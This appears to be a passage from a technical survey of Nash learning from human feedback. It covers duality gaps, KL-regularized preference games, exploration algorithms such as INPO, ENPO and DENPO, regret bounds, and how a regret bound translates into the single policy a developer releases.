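In the cycle, suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. An opponent that always writes A wins with probability $0.5 + 0.2(b - c)$, because A beats B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. Opponents that always write B or C win with probabilities $0.5 + 0.2(c - a)$ and $0.5 + 0.2(a - b)$. All three probabilities are at most 0.5 only if $a = b = c$, so the uniform policy is the only Nash policy.

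The Nash policy is uniform in that example because the margins are equal. Suppose instead that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. For a cycle of three, the Nash policy gives each response a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. The weights are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, so the policy writes them 14%, 29% and 57% of the time. A has the highest average win rate against the other two responses, 60%, yet the Nash policy writes it least often. A policy that wrote A often would be vulnerable to an opponent that wrote C, and C is hard to counter because it loses to B only narrowly.

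A Nash policy always exists when the list of responses is finite, by the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Researchers on dueling bandits therefore called it the von Neumann winner. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2015 and the phrase "Nash learning from human feedback" to a 2023 paper of that name by Munos and colleagues. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls the policy the minimax winner and notes that when a hidden reward does explain the preferences, this policy has the highest reward.

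### The duality gap

The duality gap measures how far the best opponent can beat a policy:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \text{ beats } \pi) - \min_{\pi''} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi'').$$

The first term is the highest win rate that any opponent achieves against $\pi$, and the second is the lowest win rate that $\pi$ achieves against any opponent. Because the two sides of a duel add up to 1, the same opponent is the extreme case in both. If its win rate is $w$, the gap is $w - (1 - w) = 2(w - \tfrac12)$. The two-sided gap is therefore exactly twice the one-sided shortfall

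$$\tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

| Policy in the 70% cycle | Best opponent | Opponent's win rate | One-sided shortfall | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A or B, half each | Always A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A 10%, B 30%, C 60% | Always B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Uniform | Any | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Any fixed answer has a shortfall of 0.2. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, by Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), bounds the one-sided shortfall, as do Wu and colleagues. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, by Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), bounds the two-sided gap.

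How a paper sums over rounds matters more than the factor of two. Wu and colleagues let the opponent change in every round and add up the shortfalls. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines regret against a single opponent that stays fixed for the whole run, and this regret can be much smaller. Suppose a model writes A in round 1, B in round 2, C in round 3, and then repeats the cycle. Its shortfall is 0.2 in every round, so the first sum reaches 200 after 1,000 rounds. Any fixed opponent, however, wins against one of the three, loses to another and ties with the third, so the second sum stays near zero. Low regret against a fixed opponent means that the average of the policies (here the uniform policy) is hard to beat, but every policy along the way can still be easy to beat.

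### The gap when a hidden reward exists

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best response $y^*$ wins at least as often as any other response against every possible answer. The best opponent therefore always writes $y^*$, and without a KL penalty the one-sided shortfall becomes

$$P(y^* \text{ beats } \pi) - \tfrac12.$$

This is preference regret with the best response as the comparison partner. In the running example, where A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, A beats the reference policy with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.731 + 0.6 \times 0.881 = 0.798$.

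| Policy in the running example | Reward shortfall | One-sided shortfall | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.5 | 0.298 | 0.596 |
| A 45%, C 55% | 1.1 | 0.209 | 0.419 |
| Always B | 1 | 0.231 | 0.462 |
| A 99%, a disastrous answer with reward −98 1% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The two measures can rank policies differently. For example, always writing B is better than mixing A and C by reward, but worse by win probability. More troubling, the last row shows that a policy that is catastrophic once in 100 answers looks nearly perfect under the duality gap. The worst a response can do is lose every duel, so the gap treats a disastrous answer much like a mediocre one. This makes it unreliable for detecting rare, very bad answers.

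### Adding the KL penalty

The regularized game charges each player for leaving the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The gap keeps its form, with $J_\beta$ in place of the win probability, and it is still twice the one-sided shortfall. The opponent now pays for strange answers too. Its best reply to $\pi$ multiplies each reference probability by $e^{P(y \text{ beats } \pi)/\beta}$ and rescales. The Nash policy is its own best reply:

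$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \text{ beats } \pi^*)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

This resembles the formula for the optimal policy under a reward, but $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to solve for it. In the 70% cycle from earlier, suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the Nash policy writes them about 16%, 50% and 34% of the time. It favors B because B beats C, which the reference policy writes most often, and the penalty discourages both players from moving away from C. At $\beta = 0.01$, the probabilities are 32%, 36% and 32%, close to uniform.

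The same value of $\beta$ has different effects in this game and in the reward objective. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the reward-optimal policy writes A 34% of the time, while the Nash policy of the regularized game writes it only 13% of the time. Win probabilities range from 0 to 1 and change slowly with reward, so the same penalty has more influence in the game.

Ye and colleagues say they chose win probability as the payoff "mostly for historical reasons". An alternative is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which equals the difference in rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. The game then splits into two separate reward-maximization problems, each with a KL penalty. The log-odds payoff would also count the full shortfall of the disastrous answer above. But because it has no upper limit, it requires accurate estimates of win probabilities near 0 or 1, which take many labels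 to obtain.

### Computing the Nash policy of a known game

Researchers have studied both how to compute the Nash policy of these games when the win probabilities are known and how to find it when an algorithm must learn those probabilities from duels. Ye and colleagues distinguish these two lines of work but regard them as complementary, since a learner usually has to compute the Nash policy of its estimated game.

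For a known game, most methods build on mirror descent. With step size $\alpha$, one update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha\beta}\, \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\beta}\, e^{\alpha P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t)}.$$

The last factor raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy, and the first factor pulls the policy back towards the reference. Without the penalty, the update never settles when preferences form a cycle. If the policy mostly writes C, the update raises the probability of B, which beats C, then A, which beats B, and then C again, which beats A. Only the average policy over many rounds approaches the Nash policy, and using that average requires storing and running every past model, which a developer would rather avoid.

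Researchers have therefore looked for methods whose final policy is good. Munos and colleagues (2023) make the model play against a blend of itself and the reference policy. INPO, from another team, fits the mirror-descent update directly to labelled pairs, without separately estimating each response's win rate. Zhou and colleagues point out that INPO's guarantee assumes the policy stays close to the reference throughout training, which nobody has verified.

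At each step, the extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues first computes the policy that an ordinary update would produce. It then measures win rates against that trial policy and uses them to update the original one. Each player thus responds to the opponent's predicted next policy, which damps the cycling. The distance to the regularized Nash policy is multiplied by about $1 - \alpha\beta$ at each step. With $\alpha\beta = 0.1$, 50 steps reduce it to about 0.5% of its starting value. Noise in the win rates leaves a residual error proportional to $1/(\alpha\beta^2)$, so a weaker penalty increases the error. Tiapkin and colleagues object that the practical version needs responses sampled uniformly from all possible ones, which is unrealistic when the responses are sentences.

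Tiapkin and colleagues analyze plain self-play with a neural network. Each update also changes the opponent, so progress against the old opponent may be lost against the new one. Their guarantee for plain self-play holds only if the penalty is strong enough. To remove this condition, they add a second anchor, an earlier version of the policy that they update slowly. This makes each stage of training easier without changing the final answer. They also count the comparisons their method needs, so their analysis covers learning as well as computation.

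A developer who uses another model as the judge can query it at will, so the game is close to known. The remaining risk is that the judge's preferences differ from people's. A developer who pays for human labels has to learn the game.

### Learning an unknown game

An algorithm learning under a hidden reward must estimate how good its own responses are, and in a game it must also estimate how they fare against opponents it may never have sampled. Ye and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn a good policy from a fixed dataset if the data cover the Nash policy's duels against every opponent, but they doubt that any realistic dataset does. They illustrate the problem with two Gemma models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 2 billion, and report an average KL divergence of 456 between their responses.

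The KL penalty helps here as it does with rewards. Suppose an algorithm estimates the win probabilities as $\hat P$ and uses the Nash policy $\hat\pi$ of the estimated game. Let

$$\delta(y) = P(y \text{ beats } \hat\pi) - \hat P(y \text{ beats } \hat\pi)$$

be the error in the win rate of response $y$ against $\hat\pi$. The average of $\delta$ over responses from $\hat\pi$ is zero, because any policy wins half its duels against itself in both games. In the estimated game, an opponent that plays $\pi'$ instead of $\hat\pi$ loses exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \hat\pi)$. The one-sided shortfall of $\hat\pi$ in the true game is therefore

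$$\max_{\pi'}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\delta] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big\} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(\delta)}{2\beta},$$

where the approximation holds for errors that are small compared with $\beta$. If no error exceeds $e$, the shortfall is at most $e^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, errors of 0.05 cost at most 0.0125 and errors of 0.01 at most 0.0005. Without the penalty, the limits would be 0.05 and 0.01.

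Lee and colleagues prove a quadratic bound of this kind for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that grows at least quadratically as the policy moves away from its optimum. The argument above uses an exact formula for the best reply that is specific to KL. Their proof uses only the facts that an opponent's gain from estimation errors is at most proportional to its distance from $\hat\pi$ and that the penalty for that distance grows quadratically.

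One model represents each response as a vector and uses a matrix to determine which vectors beat which. It can represent cycles. For example, suppose A, B and C sit 120 degrees apart on a circle, and the log-odds that one beats another are 0.98 times the sine of the angle between them. This reproduces the cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time, and only one number has to be learned. If the responses cover all directions well, the total shortfall grows only as $(\log T)^2$.

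The quadratic bound is least reliable for rare responses. Suppose $\beta = 0.02$ and $\hat\pi$ writes a certain response once in 10,000 answers. If the algorithm underestimates that response's win rate by 0.3, the variance formula gives a shortfall of about 0.0002. The exact formula gives 0.116, because the best opponent writes that response nearly all the time. Algorithms differ mainly in how they find such responses.

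In each batch, Ye and colleagues' algorithm fits a preference model to all labels so far and computes its Nash policy. It then finds a second policy, the "enhancer", whose duels against the Nash policy are the most uncertain given the earlier duels. The next batch pairs these two policies. If the preference model has complexity $d$, about $2d$ batches, each of size proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, suffice to produce at least one policy with a shortfall below $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The constants are large enough that with $d = 10$, a million candidate preference functions, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 59 million duels.

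Wu and colleagues improve the rate to $\log T$ with greedy sampling. Their proof finds the opponent that does best against the learned policy, then compares the learned policy with the best reply to that opponent. Because both policies face the same opponent, the errors behave like reward errors and enter the bound squared. The bound contains a factor exponential in $1/\beta$, as it does under the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues remove the dependence on $d$ for general preferences and find the same trade-off between greedy sampling and explicit exploration as with rewards.

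### When a model only duels itself

INPO draws both responses in each duel from the current policy. Nan and colleagues prove that the model may never try some useful responses, even though the policy changes over time.

Their example has three responses, G, H and K. G always beats H, H always beats K, and G and K are evenly matched. The reference policy writes G and K with probability $\epsilon = e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ each and otherwise writes H. A duel contains G or K with probability about $4\epsilon$. All other duels compare H with itself, and their labels don't distinguish between policies, so the reference policy is among those that minimize INPO's training loss. The model then stays at the reference policy and keeps sampling H.

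At $\beta = 0.02$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.0000037, and with 90% probability the first 6,700 duels all show H twice. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same is true of the first 1.8 billion duels. Throughout this time, an opponent that always wrote G would win nearly every duel against the reference policy. Its penalty is $\beta \log(1/\epsilon) = 1/4$, so its net advantage is about 1/4, and the duality gap of the reference policy is about 1/2. Nan and colleagues compute the gap only within a limited class of policies and prove that it is at least $2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This lower bound does not depend on the number of rounds, but it shrinks with $\beta$ and is about 0.14 at $\beta = 0.02$.

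The exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ comes from the choice of reference policy, which becomes worse as $\beta$ falls. If the reference policy wrote G and K once in 1,000 answers each, one of them would turn up after about 250 duels on average, whatever the value of $\beta$. Self-play has to wait about $1/\epsilon$ duels for an answer that its starting model writes with probability $\epsilon$. A weaker penalty makes rarer answers worth reaching, so the wait matters more. Xie and colleagues had found a similar failure for a loop that trains on reward-based preferences.

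### An explorer that seeks out strong opponents

The remedy by Nan and colleagues, ENPO, adds a policy whose only job is to supply informative responses. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm draws pairs with one response from an earlier version of the policy and one from the explorer. It estimates how often each response in its record beats the current policy by comparing it with fresh responses from that policy.
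2. It fits the next policy to the mirror-descent update that these win rates imply. An extra term rewards the new policy for still giving high probability to the current policy's own responses, which keeps the step from overshooting.
3. It picks a new explorer. For every candidate, it asks how strongly some alternative policy could disagree with the new policy about the candidate's responses, relative to how much the two disagree on the pairs already collected. The candidate with the largest ratio becomes the explorer.

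In the example with G, H and K, every recorded pair contains H twice, and no two policies can disagree on such a pair. The explorer can therefore pick the policy that writes G most often, so the missing duel happens almost immediately.

Nan and colleagues prove a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against a fixed opponent, up to logarithms, with no factor exponential in $1/\beta$. ENPO never fits a preference model or solves for a Nash policy. However, round $t$ in this theorem takes about $t^3$ duels rather than one, because the algorithm compares about $t^2$ recorded responses with $t$ fresh opponents each. Running 100 rounds therefore needs about 26 million labels. Since the shortfall of the averaged policy falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the number of labels grows as $T^4$, reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ labels, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the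 algorithm of Ye and colleagues. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the batch sizes.

The second algorithm, BENPO, does fit a preference model and compute its Nash policy. For each prompt, it then looks for the response whose comparison with the policy's response is most uncertain. The total gap grows as $d \log T/\beta$.

| Method | Growth of regret (total shortfall unless noted) | Factor exponential in $1/\beta$ | Needs the Nash policy of a fitted model |
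|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}$ | No | Yes |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | $\log T$ | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy sampling (Lee and colleagues) | $(\log T)^2$ | Yes, according to Nan and colleagues | Yes |
| ENPO | $\sqrt{T}$, against one fixed opponent | No | No |
| BENPO | $\log T$ | No | Yes |

Every known method with a logarithmic rate solves for the Nash policy of an estimated game. Nan and colleagues leave open whether a method can achieve this rate without doing so.

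### Results on a language model

DENPO is a simplified version of ENPO for training real models. Nan and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. They compared DENPO with INPO and XPO, the optimistic method that draws one response in each comparison from the reference policy. The table gives means over three training runs. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates under two AI judges, and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against an older GPT-4 model on 500 difficult prompts.

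| Model | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini (%) | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8 | 28.6 | 6.64 | 36.4 |
| XPO | 47.1 | 40.8 | 6.91 | 45.3 |
| INPO, default step | 53.7 | 45.8 | 6.99 | 50.8 |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0 | 44.3 | 6.93 | 50.7 |
| INPO, step 8 times larger | 30.2 | 26.8 | 5.38 | 17.7 |
| DENPO, step 8 times larger | 58.3 | 47.9 | 7.04 | 55.1 |

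At the default step size, DENPO is slightly worse than INPO on all four tests. With large steps, where the penalty $\beta$ was also four times weaker, INPO falls below the starting model while DENPO keeps improving. The best DENPO result beats the best INPO result by 4.6 points on one version of AlpacaEval and 2.1 on the other.

DENPO also uses more computing time per round, about 16 GPU-hours to INPO's 7. In a single run with nearly equal computing time, DENPO still scored higher on the first version of AlpacaEval, with 57.9 after three rounds against 54.0 for the best of six INPO checkpoints.

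It is less clear that exploration caused the method's stability at large steps. DENPO's explorer learns to favor responses whose probability rose in the latest update instead of looking for uncertain duels, so it pushes further in the direction the policy is already moving. The term that holds the policy near its previous version is a plausible explanation for the stability, and the comparison with INPO can't separate their effects because it changes both features at once.

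These experiments also do not test whether the method works when preferences are cyclic. The training labels came from a reward model that scores each answer, so a single reward explains all of them. The benchmark scores come from comparing a model with fixed opponents, without searching for its strongest opponent.

Ye and colleagues tested their approach on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a judge that takes both answers as input, so its preferences can be cyclic. Their online method beat a model trained on a fixed dataset in 78% of duels. The two methods also differ in online versus offline training, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the game formulation. Their practical enhancer picks the best of four sampled responses and does not use uncertainty.

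### Is the strongest opponent the right yardstick?

The main argument for the duality gap is that it is always defined, so a developer does not have to assume that a reward or a best response exists, and loses nothing in principle if one does. How much this matters depends on how far real preferences are from those a hidden reward would produce. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On a public test, the pairwise model picked the better answer in 94.8% of reasoning questions, and the reward model in 87.8%. In chat and safety, the two differed by less than 2 points. The pairwise model can compare two solutions side by side, which may help it find errors, so its lead is not evidence that people's preferences form cycles.

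The main argument against the duality gap is that its maximum runs over every opponent, including ones that no user would ever meet. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats D 90% of the time, but D, a flattering and empty answer, beats A 60% of the time because it fools some labelers. Because of this one odd weakness of A, the Nash policy writes A 57% of the time, B 14% and D 29%, and a policy that always writes A counts as a failure.

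One reply is that a small gap gives a strong guarantee. If a policy's shortfall is 0.02, no rival, including any released later, can win more than 52% of duels against it. A measure based on one chosen opponent does not give this guarantee.

Another reply is that the KL penalty keeps the opponent realistic, but this works only for strong penalties, which also keep the policy itself close to where it started. With the penalty, the opponent's optimal policy can make no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Nan and colleagues trained with $\beta$ between 0.0006 and 0.0025, and at 0.0025 the factor is $e^{400}$. The 200-word answer from the discussion of the KL penalty has a probability of about $e^{-139}$ under the reference policy, so that limit excludes almost nothing.

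The other common complaint is that the Nash policy randomizes its answers. In the 70% cycle, it gives different users, or the same user on different days, different answers to the same question. Swamy and colleagues defend this as fairer. If a population is split evenly between two answers, they argue, a tiny error in a learned reward makes the model always give one of them, leaving half the people dissatisfied every time. Randomizing is also easy in practice, since a language model samples its answers anyway.

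A policy can have a duality gap of zero without reflecting the range of people's preferences. If people split evenly between two answers, every policy has a gap of zero, including one that always gives the same answer. If 52% prefer the first answer, the Nash policy without a penalty gives that answer every time. It has to mix answers only when majority preferences form a cycle. Nan and colleagues cite a proof that, under broad conditions, no game built from pairwise preferences can guarantee a policy that matches the diversity of people's views.

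Mixing does not make people happier on average either. In the earlier example of three equal groups whose consistent rankings combine into a cycle, any fixed answer is the favorite of one group, the second choice of another and the last choice of the third. The uniform policy gives everyone their first, second and third choices equally often, which is fairer but satisfies the same number of people on average. If the developer can tell the groups apart, giving each its favorite is better than any single policy. Nan and colleagues mention a method, MaxMin-RLHF, that goes some way toward this by estimating a separate reward for each group and improving the model for the group it currently serves worst.

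## From a regret bound to the policy that is deployed

Regret is a sum over thousands of rounds, but the developer releases one model at the end. The notion of regret determines what a regret bound implies about that model.

### Averaging over the run

The conversion is easiest for average regret. The learner stops after $T$ rounds, picks a round at random, and then picks at random one of the two policies that supplied its responses. The expected shortfall of this policy is the regret divided by $T$, because every shortfall in the sum is equally likely to be picked. In the running example, Interleaved Filter's regret of 185 after 10,000 duels becomes an expected shortfall of 0.0185. This is called online-to-batch conversion. *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to turn preference regret into a policy.

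A developer can also make a new random pick for every answer. The result is a single policy $\bar\pi$, whose probability for each response is the average of the probabilities under $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$. With a KL penalty, this mixture does better than its members do on average:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big] - \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \bar\pi).$$

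The last term is never negative, so the mixture's suboptimality is at most the regret divided by $T$. For example, if half the policies always write A and half always write C, their suboptimalities at $\beta = 1$ are 1.07 and 1.28, which average 1.17, while the mixture's suboptimality is 0.48.

Averaging also works for the duality gap, because a mixture is never easier to beat than its members are on average. It can be much harder to beat. In the cycle where each response beats the next 70% of the time, three easily beaten policies combine into one that no opponent beats more than half the time.

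| Regret $R$ over $T$ rounds | Policy to release | What the bound implies |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | Random pick from both slots | Expected reward shortfall of $R/T$ |
| KL-regularized suboptimality | Mixture of $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ | Suboptimality of at most $R/T$ |
| One-sided shortfall, opponent changes every round | Mixture | Shortfall of at most $R/T$ |
| One-sided shortfall, one fixed opponent, no penalty | Mixture | Shortfall of exactly $R/T$ |
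| Preference regret, fixed partner | Mixture | Wins against that partner $R/T$ less often than the best policy |
| Weak regret | None | Nothing |

Weak regret is the exception. It is zero for the program that always shows A beside C, but a random pick has an expected shortfall of 1.

If the list of responses is fixed, the developer can still use the labels to find the best one. Suppose the best response is missing from at most $W$ of the $T$ duels, with $W$ below $T/3$. At most two responses can appear in $T - W$ duels or more, since three would need more than the $2T$ available places. If only one does, it is the best response. If two do, they have met at least $T - 2W$ times, and for large $T$ the better one almost always wins the majority of those labels. Language models get a new prompt in every round, so there is no fixed list and this method does not apply.

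### Average, last or best

The mixture has the cleanest guarantee, but it requires storing every past model, and 100 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters take about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the parameters would save space, but the guarantee doesn't cover the averaged model, because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters.

The mixture also preserves early mistakes. If a run uses the reference policy, which is 1.5 short of the best response, for its first 100 rounds and always writes A for the other 9,900, the mixture's shortfall is only 0.015. But one user in 100 gets an answer from the reference policy. Mixing only the second half of the run removes those answers, though it weakens the guarantee from $R/T$ to $2R/T$.

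Most developers would release the last policy instead. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that cumulative regret does not guarantee anything about that policy. Suppose an algorithm's policy always writes A, except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it writes C to test it. After 1,024 rounds its regret is 22, about 0.02 per round, but its last policy has a shortfall of 2. A developer who knows the algorithm would release the policy from the previous round, but the regret bound alone does not identify which rounds were tests.

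Ye and colleagues choose the policy that does best on a validation set of held-out prompts. Their theorem guarantees that some policy in the run is good, but it does not cover this choice. If a hidden reward exists, choosing takes fairly few labels. About 2,500 duels between two candidates estimate the win rate with a standard error of one percentage point, and a developer can estimate the KL penalty from samples without any labels.

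When preferences form a cycle, head-to-head tests can pick the wrong candidate. In the 70% cycle, a policy that always writes A wins 60% of duels against one that writes A and B half the time each. A validation test would therefore select the first policy, although its one-sided shortfall is twice as large. A proper test would have to find each candidate's strongest opponent, which is itself a training problem.

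### Simple regret and identifying the best policy

Conversion produces the deployed policy as a by-product of good behavior during learning, but an algorithm can also optimize that policy directly. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, split a learner into a rule for choosing what to try in each round and a rule for recommending one option at the end. Simple regret measures how far the recommended option falls short of the best one.

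In a trial for a severe disease, every patient who gets the wrong treatment suffers for it, so the total regret over all rounds matters. When a cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream before selling one, only the quality of the formula it sells matters.

A related goal, best-policy identification, is to name the best policy, or one within $\varepsilon$ of it, with high probability. Requiring the exact best policy suits language models poorly, because two answers can be almost equally good. If two responses differ in reward by 0.01, the better one wins 50.25% of duels, and that margin reaches three standard errors only after about 360,000 duels. Choosing the worse one gives a simple regret of only 0.01. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, prefer simple regret for this reason.

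### Why very low regret while learning can hurt

Since regret divided by $T$ bounds the expected simple regret of a random pick, one might expect that an algorithm with the lowest cumulative regret also makes the best final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues prove that for long runs the opposite holds. They consider at least three options that pay 0 or 1, with different success probabilities, all below 1. If an algorithm's expected cumulative regret is at most of order $\varepsilon(n)$ after $n$ rounds on every such problem, then for some ordering of the options its expected simple regret is at least

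$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up and $D$ is a constant that depends on the problem. This holds for any recommendation rule. The best possible cumulative regret grows as $\log n$, and inserting that gives a simple regret that falls no faster than a power of $n$. Trying all options equally often makes it fall exponentially.

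The proof considers the case where the best option happens to give no reward the first several times it is tried. An algorithm with low regret must soon mostly stop trying options that look this bad, so it tries them only about $\log n$ times in total. The chance that the best option gives no reward on all those tries is exponentially small in their number, and therefore only polynomially small in $n$. When this happens, the algorithm has no data to distinguish the best option from a worthless one. An algorithm that keeps trying every option would need to see thousands of failures in a row to make the same mistake.

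The effect is real but tiny in ordinary problems. Suppose three options give a reward with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the algorithm runs for 30,000 rounds. Bubeck and colleagues' upper bound on simple regret is then about $4 \times 10^{-45}$ for equal allocation and $3 \times 10^{-8}$ for an optimistic algorithm that recommends the option it tried most, both too small to affect a user.

For shorter runs the ranking can reverse, as Bubeck and colleagues show in theory and in simulations, because equal allocation wastes trials on clearly bad options. Language models are closer to this case, because they have far more possible responses than a developer has labels, so trying each one equally often is impossible. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a compromise called Successive Rejects, which drops one option after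 each of $K-1$ phases and comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible performance.

The conflict is easier to see with duels. Interleaved Filter uses only about 300 of its 10,000 duels for tests, so its chance of picking the wrong response can be as high as about 1 in 10,000. If it divided the 10,000 duels equally among the three pairs, the chance of B winning most of its 3,333 duels against A would be below $10^{-150}$.

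### Algorithms that aim at the final policy

Scheid and colleagues consider a practical setting with a large pool of prompts, a few dozen responses to each, and a budget for labeling $T$ pairs. They represent every response as a vector of $d$ features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Before collecting any labels, their method, ODPO, computes how often to label each pair so that the labels estimate the weights as precisely as possible in every direction that affects the choice of response. Labelers then compare all the selected pairs in one batch. For each prompt, the policy picks the response with the highest learned reward, and simple regret is the largest gap on any prompt between the true rewards of the best response and the one picked. The upper and lower bounds on this regret match up to constants and logarithms, and depend only on $T$ and $d$, however large the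 pool is.

The method selects among existing responses and leaves out the training of the language model, which will later write responses outside the pool. The guarantee therefore covers the reward model on the pool's prompts and responses, and covers the deployed policy only to the extent that it writes similar responses.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) combines an existing set of comparisons with new ones. Its algorithm, PSPL, keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and over how the environment responds to the policy's actions. In each round it draws two samples from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, and asks a rater to compare one run of each policy. At the end it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

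The bound on simple regret falls as one over the square root of the number of new comparisons, and it is lower when the old comparisons came from a more competent rater. It applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions, and its constants are large. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and old data that yield a poor policy with probability 10%, the bound after a million new comparisons is about 0.72, where the maximum possible regret is 10. A conversation with a language model has vastly more than 10 states.

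Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee, but for two variants of one algorithm. In each round, the algorithm draws a random reward function, trains a policy for it, and compares that policy with the previous one. The first variant keeps regret low by centering the draw on the current estimate of the reward. The second centers the draw on zero, so it explores where the reward is uncertain, regardless of which responses seem good. Its regret may grow linearly because it can test very bad policies until the last round, but the policy it outputs has a shortfall of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa$, the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope, can be exponential in the range of rewards.

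The first variant's regret is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$, so a policy picked at random from its run has an expected shortfall of the same order as the second variant's output. The second variant therefore gives one definite policy to release, but its rate is no better. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve both guarantees. They tested the low-regret variants on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, not on a language model.

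### Live users and paid annotators

The right goal depends on who reads the responses. Liu and colleagues distinguish two cases. If a company continually aligns a model with its users, the quality of every response matters, so the company should care about cumulative regret. If it pays annotators instead, the only cost of a bad response is paying for the label, so it should aim to find a good policy with as few labels as possible. They criticise an earlier method for using an algorithm designed for the first case but judging it by the standard of the second.

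In 2024 Liu and colleagues gave ChatGPT as an example of live collection, since it sometimes asked users to choose between two answers while keeping the quality of both high. Agnihotri and colleagues say that comparisons are typically collected in fixed batches and that choosing each one based on the last is infeasible in practice. This places most preference training closer to the annotator case.

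Even with live users, most conversations involve no duel. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and shows two answers in 1% of them. If those pairs have an average regret of 1, they add 10,000 to the day's total. A shortfall of 0.01 in the policy that answers the other 990,000 adds almost as much. If the duels improve that policy by more than about 0.01 for even one day, they therefore save more regret than they add. A company should minimize the regret of all its answers, of which the duels are a small part, and with many users it should explore more than a bound on the duels alone suggests.

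Labeling bad completions can harm annotators, who may have to read graphic or abusive text. Scheid and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that "there is no harm for anyone" when labelers rate two bad completions. A developer may also want to avoid generating some kinds of text, such as working instructions for a weapon, even for internal labeling. But these are reasons to limit particular responses, which a filter does better than a regret bound.

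A better reason to care about regret is that low regret helps avoid wasted labels. The loss under a KL penalty depends on how much the reward error varies under the optimal policy, so errors on responses that this policy never produces do not affect the loss, and labels that correct them are wasted. An algorithm with low regret samples from policies close to the optimal one, so it collects labels where errors matter.

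Responses sampled from the starting model are a poor substitute for responses from the policy being trained. Ye and colleagues cite a measurement from an earlier training run in which the model's responses were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as probable under the model in training as under the starting model. Labels on the starting model's responses give little information about text it would almost never write, so the developer needs samples from the policy as it changes. A method that samples this way naturally tends to have low regret.

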